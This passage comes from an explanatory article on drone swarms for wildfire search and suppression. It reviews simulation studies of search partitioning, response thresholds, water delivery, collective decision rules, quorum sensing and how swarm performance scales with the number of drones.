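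*Dynamic Space Partition Algorithm with an Archimedean Spiral for Wildfire Detection* (Shi, Tzoumas and Hauert, 2025) addressed that weakness by adding a spiral to the search. The turns of an Archimedean spiral are evenly spaced, so an aircraft can cover new ground on every turn. In simulation, 30 aircraft found 87.8% of the fires with the spiral and 79.8% without it. The difference was much larger with ten aircraft, which found 70% with the spiral and 44% without it. In the 2023 study, 30 aircraft using the original rule found 96%, so the two set-ups must differ, and only comparisons within each study are safe.

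A fire can also grow a lot in a day, but the 2023 score is the same whether a fire is found after ten minutes or 23 hours, and the simulated fires never grow. Passing over every point once an hour would take about 245 aircraft, even if they flew in perfect strips.

Tzoumas and colleagues also removed aircraft during the search. When an aircraft failed, its point disappeared and the remaining points moved to fill the gap. With 20 aircraft at the start, losing one made no difference, and losing ten reduced the share of fires found from 82% to 77%. The ten failures removed only about 14% of the swarm's flying hours, though, because the first happened halfway through the day and the others followed at regular intervals. In a separate test, ten new fires broke out halfway through the day in addition to the ten already burning, and the share found fell to 71%.

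The partition needs long-distance communication. The simulated aircraft exchanged the positions of their points over 4G, the mobile-phone network. Tzoumas and colleagues found that shorter communication ranges made the search worse, and they put the usual limit of mesh radios at 50 kilometres. With 20 aircraft, the points are 156 kilometres apart, so aircraft at their own points couldn't reach their nearest neighbours by mesh radio. By the spacing formula, bringing neighbouring points within 50 kilometres would take about 195 aircraft. Each aircraft must also know the total area and the number of aircraft. The method is decentralised, since each aircraft calculates its own course, but it doesn't meet Şahin's requirement that robots sense and communicate only locally.

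The flight model includes a speed and a turning limit but not fuel use. An aircraft with a range of 1,000 kilometres can fly for just under seven hours at cruising speed, so each would have to land at least three times during the day.

### Deciding who goes to the fire

When a drone finds a fire, sending every other drone to it would end the search, and sending none would let the fire grow. Social insects face a similar problem when some of them have to leave one job for another. Biologists describe their behaviour with response thresholds. Each individual has a threshold $\theta$ for a task, and the task produces a stimulus $s$, which for a fire could be the measured heat or the reported size. The probability that an individual joins in is

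$$P = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\theta^2}$$

At a stimulus of 10, a robot with a threshold of 5 joins with a probability of 100/125, or 0.8. A robot with a threshold of 20 joins with a probability of 100/500, or 0.2. When the stimulus equals the threshold, the probability is 0.5.

In a swarm of ten water carriers with a threshold of 5 and ten scouts with a threshold of 20, a stimulus of 10 sends about eight carriers and two scouts to the fire, while the other ten drones keep searching. If the fire grows and the stimulus rises to 40, about 18 of the 20 drones go. If the fire shrinks and the stimulus falls to 2, only one or two go. The size of the fire determines how many drones go, so nobody has to count them or issue orders.

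The same feedback makes up for lost drones. If five of the ten carriers break down, only about six drones respond at first. The fire then gets less water and grows, and by the time the stimulus reaches 20, nearly ten drones respond again. Because the replacements join only after the fire has grown, this kind of robustness is less useful against fires than for jobs that can wait.

The formula leaves two choices to the designer, the first of which is how often a drone decides. A scout with a 0.2 chance of joining each minute has an 89% chance of joining within ten minutes. If drones at the fire also have a chance $q$ of leaving each minute, then in the long run a drone spends a share $P/(P+q)$ of its time there. When $q$ is 0.1, a carrier spends 89% of its time at the fire and a scout spends 67%, so repeated decisions remove most of the division of labour between them.

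The designer must also decide how the stimulus accounts for drones already on their way. If 20 drones receive a report of a large fire at the same moment, most of them may set off before the first one arrives and starts to reduce the heat. To avoid this, each drone could broadcast a message when it sets off, which would lower the stimulus for the others.

In *An Efficient Approach with Dynamic Multi-Swarm of UAVs for Forest Firefighting*, John, Harikumar and colleagues use fixed limits instead of probabilities. They simulated 15 drones searching in small groups for five fires in a 10 by 10 kilometre area. Each group heads in the direction where one of its members measures the fastest rise in temperature. It takes long steps at first and switches to short ones once the temperature passes a threshold. When one member finds a fire, the rest of its group follows. A second group that finds the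 same fire joins in only if the number of groups already there is below a maximum and either the fire exceeds a set size or few fires remain. Otherwise it looks for another fire.

Seven groups of two or three drones took 24 minutes on average to find all five fires and 72 minutes to put them out. Three groups of five took 42 and 107 minutes. The best rival method, in which drones searched individually, took 53 and 180 minutes. The area of the fires grew by 48% with seven groups and by 132% with that rival method. Both the search and the firefighting contributed to the gain, since each drone also had its own equal sector of the fire to spray.

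The largest simulated fire measured 600 by 500 metres at the start, far too large for small drones to have a realistic chance of putting it out. To overcome this, John and colleagues let each drone spray at a constant rate without its tank ever running empty. They also assumed that, towards the end of the mission, the drones would know roughly how many fires were left. A real swarm would need some way to obtain this group-level information.

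### Attacking the fire

Drones at a fire have to arrange themselves around it. *A Distributed Control Framework for a Team of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Pham, La and colleagues, 2017) simulates drones that film a growing fire but carry no water. They receive the fire's location in advance. Each drone continually moves in whichever direction most improves the group's picture of the fire, and the edge counts for more than the centre. If two cameras' views overlap, the drones move apart. A drone climbs to see more ground and descends to see the edge more sharply. Each drone needs information only from neighbours within radio range, and together they follow the fire as it spreads.

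Innocente and Grasso (2019), in *Self-Organising Swarms of Firefighting Drones*, let the drones change the fire. They calculated how heat spreads through short grass on a field 100 metres square, and each water drop cooled the cells around it. They calibrated the spread against FARSITE, an established fire simulator. Each drone measured the temperature directly below it once a second and remembered the hottest place it had found. It also knew the hottest place in the memory of the whole swarm. Its next target was

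$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{target}} = \mathbf{x}_t + \omega(\mathbf{x}_t-\mathbf{x}_{t-1}) + \varphi(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{x}_t)$$

The first two terms carry the drone onwards in its current direction, and $\omega$, usually 0.75, sets how strongly. The last term pulls it towards $\mathbf{p}$, a random point in the rectangle between the hottest place it has found and the hottest place the swarm has found. The strength of the pull, $\varphi$, is also random. Engineers call this kind of rule particle swarm optimisation, and normally use it to search for the best solution to a mathematical problem that doesn't change. A fire moves, so a drone that had found nothing hotter for ten seconds replaced the place in its memory with a random one, which kept some drones exploring. Whenever a drone found a place hotter than the one in its memory, it dropped 40 of its 120 kilograms of water.

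The simulated drones took off 20 seconds after ignition. Innocente and Grasso ran each case 31 times, with fires that started at either one or four points. Each run lasted eight minutes.

| Starting points | Drones | Fires put out (of 31) | Fires abandoned while still burning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 40 | 19 | 6 |
| 1 | 50 | 28 | 2 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 1 |
| 1 | 70 | 29 | 2 |
| 4 | 70 | 0 | 1 |
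| 4 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 90 | 22 | 3 |
| 4 | 100 | 28 | 0 |
| 4 | 110 | 31 | 0 |

The runs counted in neither column ended with the drones still fighting the fire. The success rate rises steeply over a narrow range of swarm sizes because a swarm that cools the grass more slowly than the fire heats it never catches up. A fire service that sent 80 drones instead of 100 to the four-point fire would lose most of its chance of success.

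The drones abandoned a fire and flew home when none of them could find a hot place any more, and the fire then grew back. At 10 m/s, with one measurement a second, a drone flies 10 metres between measurements and can miss a small patch of embers. This distance, which also governed collisions in the previous section, limits how reliably drones can tell that a fire is out. Against the single-point fire, even 70 drones twice left too early, so slower flight or a wider sensor would probably help more than extra drones.

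Innocente and Grasso also removed one drone every 15 seconds from a swarm of 100 fighting the four-point fire. The swarm put the fire out in 20 of 31 runs instead of 28, with about 75 drones left on average. In most of the failed runs, the fire kept growing slowly without getting out of control. Innocente and Grasso acknowledge that 31 runs are too few for precise success rates.

The early launch matters most for judging these results. Left alone, the single-point fire covered about 1,300 m² after eight minutes, and the four drone stations in the first section's example needed up to nine minutes to reach a fire. The 100 drones also carry a lot of water, lifting 12 tonnes at once (120 kilograms each) to protect a field 100 metres square. The simulation has no wind, the drones refill and recharge instantly at their stations, and they can pass through one another. (Grasso and Innocente's collision-avoidance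 rule, described in the previous section, came two years later.) The shared memory of the hottest place also depends on every drone being able to communicate with every other.

### How much water arrives?

Ausonio, Bagnerini and Ghio (2020), in *Drone swarms in fire suppression activities*, started from the water instead of the control rule. They imagined a mobile platform near the fire that changes the drones' batteries and water containers automatically. If $n$ drones carry $L$ litres each and a round trip takes $\Delta t$ minutes, the platform delivers a flow of $nL/\Delta t$. Dividing this by the flow $C$ that stops one metre of the fire's edge gives the length of edge that the drones can hold:

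$$m = \frac{n\,L}{\Delta t\,C}$$

A platform with 120 drones, each carrying 20 litres and taking six minutes per trip, delivers 400 litres a minute. Ausonio and colleagues calculated $C$ from the heat balance of burning Mediterranean scrub. In a wind of 20 km/h and with fairly dry vegetation, 400 litres a minute stops 70 to 75 metres of a low-intensity fire. Holding a kilometre would take about 14 such platforms, or 1,680 drones in total. If the platform has to stand further away and a trip takes 12 minutes, the same number of drones stops half the length of fire.

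Ausonio and colleagues also simulated a fire on flat ground of about 200 by 200 metres, with the drones arriving 15 minutes after ignition. One platform only slowed the fire, and two extinguished it. Fifteen minutes is a more realistic arrival time than 20 seconds, but the simulation contains no individual drones. It places a continuous flow of water on the part of the fire's edge nearest the platform, and how to direct the drones is left to future work. With 120 drones on six-minute trips, a platform would have to land one drone and launch another every three seconds, day and night, in smoke and gusts. Ghio, one of the three authors, holds a patent on such a system, which the paper discloses.

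Wind affects how fast the fire spreads in this calculation but doesn't affect the drones or the falling water. The other simulations also leave out wind's effect on the drones, although strong winds are common at large fires. Tzoumas and colleagues chose an aircraft that can withstand winds of 56 to 70 km/h. Flying back and forth along a 60 km/h wind would reduce its average ground speed from 144 to 119 km/h and the area it scans by 17%. The simulations also leave out crewed aircraft. Ausonio and colleagues intend their drones to work alongside crewed aircraft and ground crews, but a firefighting plane that needs the same airspace could force the drones to stop delivering water.

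In the simulations that include a search, fire is the only source of heat. But a sun-warmed rock face or a chimney would trigger the same rules as a fire. With the thresholds in the earlier example, a false stimulus of 10 would draw half the drones away from the search.

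## How does a swarm agree that a fire is real?

To avoid responding to false alarms, a swarm can first send a few drones to inspect a reported fire and compare their readings, but these won't always agree. One drone may detect a hot patch through a gap in the trees while another detects only treetops, and every sensor is sometimes wrong. Without a central controller to collect the readings, the drones need rules for turning conflicting readings into one decision.

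Roboticists study this kind of agreement as the best-of-n problem. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2014), in *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*, define it for a swarm that faces $n$ options, each with a quality between 0 and 1. The swarm solves the problem if all its robots settle on the best option. The options can be places, such as two fires that need the same water, or answers, such as "fire" and "no fire", where the quality of each answer is the strength of the evidence for it.

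### Copying a neighbour

Honeybees choose a new nest site by a process that Valentini and colleagues adapted for robots. A bee that has visited a good site dances for longer than one that has visited a poor site, so it influences more of the others. In the robot version, the weighted voter model, every robot always favours one option and repeats four steps:

1. The robot visits the option it favours and estimates its quality.
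2. It returns and advertises that option to its neighbours, for an average time proportional to the estimate.
3. It picks one advertising neighbour at random and adopts that neighbour's opinion.
4. It visits the option it now favours, and the cycle starts again.

No robot ever compares the two options. The swarm shifts towards the better one because its supporters advertise for longer and reconsider less often. From the equations of Valentini and colleagues, the share $x$ of robots that favour option A changes at the rate

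$$\dot{x} = \frac{w_A w_B}{w_A+w_B}\cdot\frac{1}{g}\left(\frac{1}{\rho_B}-\frac{1}{\rho_A}\right)$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the shares of robots currently advertising each option, $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the two qualities, and $g$ is the average advertising time for an option of quality 1. The rate is positive whenever A is better and both options have advertisers. If A has quality 1, the bracket equals 1 when B is half as good and only 0.11 when B is 90% as good, so a close decision proceeds about nine times more slowly.

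The equations describe an infinitely large swarm, which always settles on the better option. In a swarm of 20 or 100 robots, a run of chance encounters can lead every robot to the worse one.

### Following the majority

In *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots* (2016), Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues changed only the third step. Each robot collects the opinions of several neighbours, adds its own and adopts the majority opinion. In a tie, it keeps its current opinion.

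Majority rule makes a lead grow faster than copying a single neighbour does. If 60% of the robots favour A, a robot that copies one random neighbour adopts A with probability 0.6. If it instead adopts the majority view among five random opinions, the probability rises to 0.68, and with 25 opinions it rises to 0.85. But the rule also amplifies a lead for the wrong option. If A is correct but only 40% of the robots favour it, a majority of five favours it with probability 0.32. Swarms whose robots sample more opinions therefore tend to decide faster but less accurately.

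Valentini and colleagues tested the rule on 100 Kilobots in an arena of 1 by 1.9 metres, with a meeting area in the middle and a site at each end. Half of the robots favoured each site at the start. One site was twice as good as the other, and beacons at each site transmitted its quality, so the robots didn't have to measure it themselves. In ten runs, each robot could count up to five opinions including its own, and in another ten, up to 25. The averages were 4.4 and 8.6, the second well below its limit because few robots had 24 neighbours in range.

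In all 20 runs, a large majority of the robots favoured the better site after 90 minutes. The swarm reached 90% agreement after 55 to 69 minutes with the higher limit and after 66 to 80 minutes with the lower one (95% confidence intervals). The swarm never chose the worse site, so the evidence that larger groups are less accurate comes only from the mathematical models. The modelled swarm was also about three times faster than the real one, possibly because the real robots got in one another's way. The robots almost never all agreed, partly because some broke down or moved too badly to reach a site.

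In the models, the majority rule was 1.89 times as fast as the voter model under the experiment's conditions, and up to 20 times as fast when the two options were almost equally good.

### Black and white floors

Drones at a suspected fire have to measure the evidence themselves. Valentini, Brambilla and colleagues studied this in *Collective Perception of Environmental Features in a Robot Swarm* by having robots work out whether black or white tiles covered more of a floor. They used 20 e-pucks, wheeled robots 7 cm across, on a floor 2 metres square. At the start, ten robots favoured black and ten favoured white. Each robot measured how much of its time it spent over its favoured colour.

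The experiment compared the voter model, the majority rule and direct comparison. In direct comparison, robots broadcast their estimates as well as their opinions, and a robot switches opinion if a random neighbour has a different opinion and a higher estimate. Valentini and colleagues ran each combination of rule and floor 15 times.

| Floor (black/white) | Rule | Average time to full agreement (s) | Correct runs (of 15) |
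|---|---|---|---|
| 66% / 34% | Majority rule | 138 | 14 |
| 66% / 34% | Voter model | 179 | 15 |
| 66% / 34% | Direct comparison | 76 | 15 |
| 52% / 48% | Majority rule | 184 | 10 |
| 52% / 48% | Voter model | 362 | 14 |
| 52% / 48% | Direct comparison | 303 | 15 |

The second floor is hard for a single robot to judge. Each measurement lasted ten seconds on average, enough to cross about 16 tiles at top speed. With so few tiles, the typical error in the estimated share of black is about 12 percentage points, three times the difference between the colours. Using the voter model, the swarm still chose correctly in 14 of 15 runs because it combined many such measurements. With the majority rule, it took half as long but chose wrongly in a third of the runs.

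Fifteen runs are too few to show a meaningful difference between 14 successes and 15. Valentini and colleagues also simulated each setting 1,000 times. On the hard floor, the voter model and direct comparison were considerably less accurate in simulation than with real robots. Direct comparison also became much slower with 100 robots.

Five drones around one suspected fire can each broadcast their reading once and count all five results, so they don't need any of these rules. Repeated exchanges between neighbours become useful when the swarm is large, its messages are small, or few of its members can reach one another at any one time.

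### Deadlock or a confident mistake

Robots don't always base their opinions on a fair sample of their neighbours' views. Some may never change their opinions, some may adopt whatever they have just sensed, and some may receive altered messages. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) show in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* that all three disturbances have the same mathematical effect on the swarm as a whole. They used models, simulations and 24 experiments with 50 Kilobots on a floor of red and blue tiles.

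The voter model performed poorly. When one option was 92% as good as the other, the swarm reached a stable majority only if disturbances caused no more than about 5% of opinion updates. Even at 5%, the swarm split about evenly if three quarters of those disturbances pointed towards the worse option.

Zakir and colleagues compared this with cross-inhibition, another rule based on honeybees. A robot that receives an opposing opinion becomes undecided instead of switching, and only undecided robots adopt a neighbour's opinion. Under this rule, the swarm formed a clear majority even when disturbances caused up to about 40% of updates. The limit was 17% in a variant where robots immediately switch to what they have sensed. The swarm also decided faster with cross-inhibition, but it sometimes settled on the worse option.

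Zakir and colleagues generally prefer cross-inhibition for quick decisions. It suits drones that must choose which of two fires gets their water, since a split swarm might stop neither. It is less suitable for deciding whether a fire is real, because once the whole swarm agrees that there is no fire, nobody has a reason to look again. A deadlock is a useful sign that the evidence conflicts, and the swarm can respond by sending another drone or asking an operator.

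A clear majority doesn't show that one option was better. *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (2026) analyses ten runs in which 100 Kilobots, some of them sending no signals, chose between two identical sites. The swarm stayed undecided for a while and then settled on one site.

When several alarms come in at once, the swarm must rank them by urgency instead of choosing just one. *Collective Ranking of Environmental Signals through Gaussian Belief Propagation* (2026) addresses this problem and describes an earlier comparison by Shan and Mostaghim. In that comparison, robots that voted with ranked lists coped better with sensor noise and large swarms than robots that merged their beliefs, but they took longer and their final opinions varied more.

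### How many are enough?

Drones that wait for complete agreement may wait forever, so they need a quorum, the share of drones that must agree before the group acts. Some ants judge whether enough nestmates have gathered at a new nest site by how often they bump into one another. A robot can estimate the share from the messages it receives, but it may count the same neighbour many times.

In *Stochastic Filtering for Quorum Sensing in Robot Swarms under Anonymous Communication*, Oddi, Reina and Trianni (2026) measured the effect of this double counting in simulations of 25 and 100 Kilobots. The robots' opinions were fixed and their messages were anonymous. When each robot simply stored the latest messages, the swarm detected a quorum reliably only if support was far above the threshold. When support was above 90% but still below the threshold, robots sometimes detected a quorum that didn't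 exist. Discarding stored messages partly at random improved accuracy but slowed detection. Ignoring the messages next in line to be discarded reduced brief errors further, although the remaining errors lasted longer.

Oddi and colleagues left robots' names out of messages to save memory and let the swarm grow. A drone has far more memory than a Kilobot, so drones in a fire swarm should label each message with its sender. Without these labels, some drones may detect the quorum and fly to the fire while the rest continue searching. The 100 Kilobots in the earlier experiment already labelled their messages, using a random 16-bit number for each robot.

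### Five drones and a hot rock

Even perfect counting can't correct an error that all the drones share. Suppose five drones inspect a site, each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The probability that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} \approx 0.94$$

Now suppose that in 10% of cases something misleads all five drones at once, such as sun-heated rock that looks like fire or thick smoke that hides one. In the other 90%, they err independently as before. The majority is then right in 0.9 × 0.94, or about 85%, of cases. This drop is partly because each drone is now right only 72% of the time. If each were still right 80% of the time overall, the majority would be right in about 89% of cases. Adding drones can't raise the majority's accuracy above 90%, whereas if all errors were independent, a majority of 25 drones would be right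 more than 99.9% of the time.

Shared errors also make a unanimous result weaker evidence of a fire. Suppose one alarm in ten is a real fire. If the drones' errors were independent, five confirmations would raise the probability of a fire from 10% to 99%. With the shared error, all five drones confirm a real fire in 0.9 × 0.8⁵, or 29.5%, of cases, and a false alarm in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵, or 10.0%. Five confirmations then raise the probability to only about 25%. One confirmation raises it to 22%, so the other four add almost no evidence.

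Agreement among similar sensors is therefore weak evidence, and confirmation from a different kind of sensor helps more. For example, if a gas sensor is also right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the cameras' errors, its confirmation raises the probability of a fire from 25% to 57%. A second look later can also help, because a fire usually spreads, unlike a rock.

*Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors* (2022) reports a method that works even with extremely inaccurate sensors. Combining readings can cancel errors that differ from robot to robot, but not an error they all share. The 80% and 10% in this example are assumptions, and a fire service would have to measure how often its own drones are wrong at the same time. Decoy fires, like those in the finals of the XPRIZE wildfire competition, can help with this. Drones that deliberately send false reports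 are a separate problem.

### What a mistake costs

A false alarm wastes a flight and takes drones away from the search, but a missed fire can burn down a town. The quorum should reflect this difference rather than weight both mistakes equally, as a simple majority does.

The table uses the earlier example of five drones with independent errors and one real fire in ten alarms. It shows the weighted total of mistakes per 100 alarms, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed fire as either 20 or 100.

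| Votes needed | Real fires missed | False alarms accepted | Cost if a miss counts 20 | Cost if a miss counts 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 67% | 61 | 61 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 26% | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 17 | 63 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.7% | 53 | 263 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% | 134 | 672 |

Three votes are best when a missed fire is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and two are best when it is 100 times as bad. If all five drones must agree, the swarm misses two thirds of the fires. Lowering the quorum doesn't correct errors that all the drones share. If smoke hides one fire in ten from all five, the swarm misses at least 10% of fires however few votes it requires.

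The threshold should also depend on the response. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a fire, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

where $C_F$ is the cost of responding to a false alarm and $C_M$ is the cost of failing to respond to a real fire. If a miss costs 100 times as much as one drone's wasted flight, the threshold for sending that drone is about 1%, so it should check every alarm in the example. If sending half the swarm for nothing would cost as much as missing the fire, the threshold is 50%. Five matching thermal cameras, at 25%, don't justify that response, but the same cameras and a gas sensor, at 57%, do.

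The right quorum depends on the weather. On a hot, dry afternoon, a missed fire is likely to spread faster, which is a reason to lower the quorum. But the sun also heats the rocks, so false alarms become more common and agreement among thermal cameras is weaker evidence of a fire.

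## When does a group achieve more than its members would separately?

Once a swarm agrees that a fire is real, it can send more drones, but twenty drones cost about twenty times as much as one. Whether they are worth it depends on how much they achieve together. Supporters of swarms often say that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts, and we can turn this into a measurement:

$$S(N) = \frac{P(N)}{N \times P(1)}$$

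Here $P(N)$ is the performance of $N$ robots, measured so that higher is better, and $P(1)$ is that of one robot under the same conditions. Suppose one drone finds two fires an hour. If ten drones find 30, $S$ is 30/(10 × 2), or 1.5, and each drone finds 50% more fires than it would alone. If ten drones find only 12, $S$ is 0.6, which means they obstruct one another or duplicate work. Researchers call the gain superlinear when $S$ is above 1 and sublinear when it is below 1.

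Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg describe in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* experiments by Sugawara and coworkers with robots that collected small pucks. Without communication, the time to finish the job was inversely proportional to the number of robots, $N$, so $S$ was 1. In another version, a robot that found a puck broadcast a signal that drew others to it. The time then usually fell faster, in proportion to $1/N^k$ with $k$ between 1 and 2. If $k$ is 1.5, four robots finish in an eighth of the time one robot needs, and $S$ is 2.

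The ratio breaks down when one robot alone achieves nothing, because $P(1)$ is then zero. Hamann and Reina (2020), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, treat the gain as infinite. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone choose a group size, since the gain is as infinite for two robots as for 200. A more useful baseline is the smallest group that can do the job. If that group has $m$ robots, the ratio becomes

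$$S_m(N) = \frac{P(N)/N}{P(m)/m}$$

### A stick that takes two robots

In *Collaboration through the exploitation of local interactions in autonomous collective robotics*, Ijspeert, Martinoli and colleagues designed a task that one robot can't do. They placed four sticks in holes in a round arena 80 cm across. The robots were Kheperas, small wheeled machines with a gripper, and the sticks were too long for one robot to pull out. A robot that found a stick lifted it halfway and waited. If no help came within a set time, it let go and moved on. If a second robot found the same stick from the opposite side, it pulled the stick out completely. The robots sent no messages. The second robot detected that another was holding the stick because its own arm rose more slowly than usual.

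Ijspeert and colleagues tested groups of two to six real robots with four waiting times between 5 and 500 seconds, running each combination once for about 20 minutes. They also ran a detailed simulation five times per setting and a simpler probabilistic model 100 times. Robots in larger groups pulled out more sticks each on average, so $S_2$ was above 1. The real robots' results were close to the simulated ones, but one run per combination is too few to measure the gain precisely.

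An equation from Lerman and colleagues explains the gain. The rate at which robots pull out sticks is

$$R = \tilde{\alpha}\,N_s\,N_g$$

where $N_s$ is the number of robots searching, $N_g$ is the number holding a stick and $\tilde{\alpha}$ is how often a given searcher finds a given holder. If a larger group has twice as many of each, it pulls out four times as many sticks, or twice as many per robot.

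A superlinear gain can't continue as more robots are added to an arena of fixed size. The probabilistic model predicted a superlinear gain up to seven robots, almost linear growth up to 11, and then a rapid fall. With 13 robots, it predicted no success at all, because the robots would detect one another everywhere. Ijspeert and colleagues thought the model exaggerated this effect, but they couldn't check because they had only six robots.

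When robots outnumbered sticks, a robot holding a stick did best to wait as long as necessary, since another was always free to help. But if there were fewer robots than sticks, robots that waited this long could all end up holding different sticks, with none left to help. In simulation, a pair in which one robot waited 5 seconds and the other 500 pulled out about 50% more sticks than the best pair with equal waiting times.

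### Robots in one another's way

When a job needs only one robot, as most do, each extra robot tends to slow the others down. Lerman and Galstyan (2002), in *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, analysed this interference in robots that collect objects. When the robots only had to pick objects up, larger groups collected more in total, but each robot collected less.

In a version of the task in which robots also carry pucks to a home area, two robots that come close stop, turn through a random angle and drive on. Lerman and colleagues estimate the time to bring a puck home as

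$$\tau_h = \tau_0\,(1 + \alpha'\,\tau\,N)$$

where $\tau_0$ is the time without interference, $\tau$ is the time lost in each encounter and $\alpha'$ is the rate at which a robot on its way home meets any given other robot. With their values of 16 seconds, 3 seconds and 0.08 per second, a trip takes about 35 seconds in a group of five and 54 seconds in a group of ten. In simulations with 20 pucks and up to ten robots, each encounter also took longer in larger groups, because robots often had to dodge several times in a row.

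Each added robot reduced the output per robot, so $S$ was below 1 for every group. Larger groups still finished sooner, up to an optimal size beyond which adding robots slowed the group down. The home area was at the edge of the arena, where robots crowded together, whereas Sugawara's robots delivered to the centre. Lerman and colleagues think this difference explains why Sugawara found no drop in output per robot among robots that didn't communicate.

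*Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* reports that a swarm's performance can fall when each robot learns to minimise its own time spent on collisions. For example, a robot could avoid the crowd by staying away from home, but it would deliver nothing.

### Why performance rises, peaks and falls

Hamann (2012), in *Towards Swarm Calculus*, describes performance as the product of cooperation and interference:

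$$P(N) = a\,N^b\,e^{cN}, \qquad c < 0$$

The constant $a$ sets the scale. The term $N^b$ represents what the robots could achieve if they never got in one another's way, and $e^{cN}$ represents the losses from crowding. An exponential loss is plausible because a robot that swerves can force several neighbours to swerve as well. Dividing by $N \times P(1)$ gives

$$S(N) = N^{\,b-1}\,e^{\,c(N-1)}$$

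The table sets $c$ to −0.1 and compares robots that only work side by side ($b=1$) with robots that help one another ($b=2$). Performance is relative to that of one robot. The values are illustrative, not measured.

| Robots | Performance, $b=1$ | $S$, $b=1$ | Performance, $b=2$ | $S$, $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.67 | 17 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 41 | 4.1 |
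| 20 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 60 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 0.06 | 50 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 32 | 0.81 |

Robots that work side by side have an $S$ below 1 from the second robot onwards, but ten of them do four times as much as one, so a low $S$ is no reason to send only one drone if time is short. Among robots that help one another, each robot achieves most in a group of ten, but the group achieves most with 20. Thirty robots do less than 20 even though $S$ is still 1.7, so a buyer who checks only that $S$ is above 1 could buy 30 drones when 20 would do more.

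Hamann fitted the curve to Lerman and Galstyan's results and to those from two other swarm tasks. The fit was good, but a curve with several adjustable constants can fit many sets of data, and Hamann doubts that $b$ directly measures the amount of cooperation.

Hamann and Reina model each robot as working alone, interacting with others or blocked. In one example, they keep the rates at which robots switch between these states the same and change only how much an interacting robot contributes. If it contributes nothing, performance peaks and then falls as robots are added. If it contributes eight times as much as a robot working alone, the gain becomes superlinear. The same switching between states can therefore help the group in one task and hinder it in another.

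A superlinear gain is physically possible because each added robot brings its own motors, sensors and body. Three linked robots can cross a gap that stops one robot, because they have more traction and a longer base. The comparison must keep the job the same size. If the experimenter widened the gap with every robot added, no group could cross it.

### Three different claims

People who say that a swarm is more than the sum of its parts may mean that the group can do something no member can, that each robot achieves more in the group, or that the group shows a pattern nobody programmed. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Sugawara's communicating robots achieved more per robot, although a single robot could collect pucks too. If a central planner sent two robots to the same stick, they would do something neither could do alone, but without emergence. The crowding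 around the home area is a pattern nobody programmed, but it slows the robots down.

In emergent taxis, a task Hamann describes, a swarm shows both a new ability and an unprogrammed pattern. The swarm has to reach a light, but each robot's sensor detects only whether the light is visible, not its direction. Robots nearer the light cast shadows on those behind them. Robots in the light keep a larger distance from others than robots in shadow do, so when a lit robot and a shaded one approach each other, the lit one turns away first. This produces a slight drift towards the light. Robots also turn round when they have too few neighbours, which keeps the swarm together. The swarm reaches the light although no robot can locate it, and a robot on its own would have nothing to guide it.

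In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defined the idea of an unprogrammed pattern more strictly. A group-level property is weakly emergent if it follows completely from the individuals' rules and circumstances but can be derived only by simulation. None of these experiments requires strong emergence, in which a group would have powers that don't follow from its parts at all.

Bedau's definition excludes some properties that are emergent in the ordinary sense. Lerman and colleagues estimate the long-run rate of stick-pulling by solving a quadratic equation, which is as quick for 5,000 robots as for five. As far as their approximation holds, this average is not weakly emergent, even though no robot's program contains it. Predicting which stick comes out next still requires a simulation. The definition is hard to apply because nobody can easily prove that there is no shortcut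 to simulation. It is still useful to engineers because, without a shortcut, they have to run the swarm or simulate it to find out what it does.

### Does "collective intelligence" mean anything more?

Innocente and Grasso write that collective intelligence lets social animals accomplish tasks "far beyond the aggregation of their individual capabilities". This could mean that the group has a new ability or that $S$ is above 1, and both can be tested without using the word "intelligence". Larger swarms generally put out more fires in their simulations, but this doesn't isolate the benefit of coordination, because a larger group carries more water and might beat a smaller one even if its drones were uncoordinated.

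The term would be more informative if it meant only gains that come from sharing information. Researchers can test for these gains by comparing the same group of robots with and without sharing. In simulations by Ijspeert and colleagues, signalling for help after gripping a stick nearly doubled the success rate of the smallest groups. Their probabilistic model, adjusted to fit these simulations, predicted that signalling would do harm in groups of more than nine, because several robots would answer the same call and get in one another's way. *Communication in Multi-Robot Search and Retrieval* reports a weaker benefit in robots that recruited others with a light. Their completion times varied less, but the average did not fall significantly, because the robots spent time recruiting instead of wandering at random.

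Pooling noisy opinions about a fire can also produce a gain of this kind. Collective intelligence in this narrower sense may cause a new ability or a higher $S$, but it is not a separate achievement. The word "intelligence" also suggests competence at many different problems, and a swarm tuned for one task provides no evidence of that.

### Searching, dropping water and relaying messages

Drones that search separate strips of forest have an $S$ of at most about 1, and any overlap lowers it. The choice of measure can also lower $S$. In simulations by Tzoumas and colleagues, 20 aircraft found 82% of the fires and 40 found them all, so the share found per aircraft fell from 4.1 to 2.5 percentage points. Part of this fall was unavoidable because no group can find more than 100% of the fires.

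Another measure can make the same search look superlinear. If the edge of a fire advances at a steady speed, the burnt area grows with the square of time. Ten drones that find the fire in a tenth of the time that one drone would need therefore find it at a hundredth of the size. $S$ is 1 if performance means speed of detection, but 10 if it means one divided by the burnt area. The smaller fire is a real benefit, but it results from how fires grow, not from cooperation. A fire service should choose the measure before a trial.

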